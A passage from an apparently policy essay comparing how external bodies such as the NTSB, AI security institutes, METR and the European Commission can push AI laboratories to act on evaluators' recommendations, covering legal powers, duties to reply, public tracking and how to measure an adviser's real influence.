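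The accord, which Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is voluntary. It encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which appears to reprint a CNBC article. A company could satisfy that wording with an auditor it picked and paid, who saw very little, or with one working on METR's terms. The details therefore depend on what evaluators can negotiate.

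Formal access may also be worth less if employees are afraid to talk. According to the same article, OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to engage with third parties. An evaluator could ask for a contractual right to interview staff in private, as METR has proposed.

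### What only legal power makes feasible

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. Without a company's permission, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access through the model's interface or source code. If a provider breaks the rules, or an evaluation raises serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require corrective measures. It can restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

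These powers matter most for candidates that a company would resist. Among the six invented candidates, they make the biggest difference to third-party audits (D) when a laboratory refuses auditors, and to incident reporting (A) when a laboratory would rather hide its failures. They also help with measures that a company would willingly take if doing so didn't benefit its rivals, since a legal duty applies to every company in the same market. Only a body with such powers could make a reluctant company take a dangerous model off sale.

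Legal power does little for the others. The resource hub (C) and the agent test suite (E) need money and skill. An order to build tamper-resistant hardware (B) would not solve the engineering problem, though it might create a market for a solution. An international agreement (F) needs the consent of states that the Commission has no authority over.

An enforcer has to justify its decisions in terms of the law, while an adviser can recommend something merely because it seems wise. Companies may also share less with an inspector who can fine them than with an adviser who can't. The NTSB can criticize regulators too, because Congress made it independent of the department that regulates transport for that purpose.

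### Comparing the arrangements

| Body | Duty to reply | Access to data | Public tracking | Partner with legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | By law for the Transportation Secretary; a request to everyone else | By law | Every recommendation and its status | Transport regulators and Congress |
| UK AI Security Institute | None | By agreement | Selected results | No dedicated AI regulator |
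| CAISI | None | By agreement | Selected results | No national AI regulator |
| METR at Anthropic | None reported | Broad, by agreement | Its own reports, with redactions it can contest | None |
| Auditors under the White House accord | None | Left to each company | Left to each company | None |
| European Commission | Providers must answer its demands for information | By law | Limited by confidentiality rules | Can enforce the law itself |

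The NTSB is the only adviser with all four, so its record is a poor guide to what an AI institute could achieve with one or none. Its acceptance rate also can't show which of the four contributes most. The history of train control suggests that the legal partner matters a great deal for expensive changes, and the quick repair of ChatGPT Agent suggests that cheap ones may need only a good finding.

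A duty to reply and public tracking would be the easiest practices for AI bodies to copy, because a laboratory could agree to both by contract. It could promise to answer each METR recommendation within 90 days, giving either a timetable for carrying it out or reasons for refusing, and let METR publish the status of each one. Security flaws would have to stay confidential until the laboratory had fixed them. The agreement would reveal few trade secrets, so a laboratory that rejected it would be less credible if it claimed that secrecy was its only concern.

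### Would the changes have happened anyway?

A body can raise its acceptance rate by recommending only what recipients already want to do. Suppose one adviser makes 100 recommendations and recipients accept 82, of which they would have carried out 70 anyway. A bolder adviser also makes 100, and recipients accept 40, of which they would have carried out 5 anyway. The first adviser's acceptance rate is about twice as high, but it caused 12 changes while the bolder adviser caused 35.

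The NTSB is probably not an extreme case of the first kind. It recommended train control before anyone could build it, and it has left 197 disputed recommendations open. But staff may still soften a proposal they expect a regulator to reject, and the database would contain only the softer version. Accidents also create public pressure, which may lead companies to make changes whatever the board recommends. The bias could be worse for AI evaluators, who need the laboratory's goodwill to keep their access and publish no list of the recommendations they decided not to make.

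An AI institute could collect better evidence of its influence from the start. Before sending a finding, it could ask the laboratory what changes it already had planned, and afterwards count only changes the laboratory had not listed. For minor findings with no security risk, it could also post a random half on a public tracker and send the rest privately. If laboratories acted on many more of the public half, the institute would know that publicity made them more likely to act.
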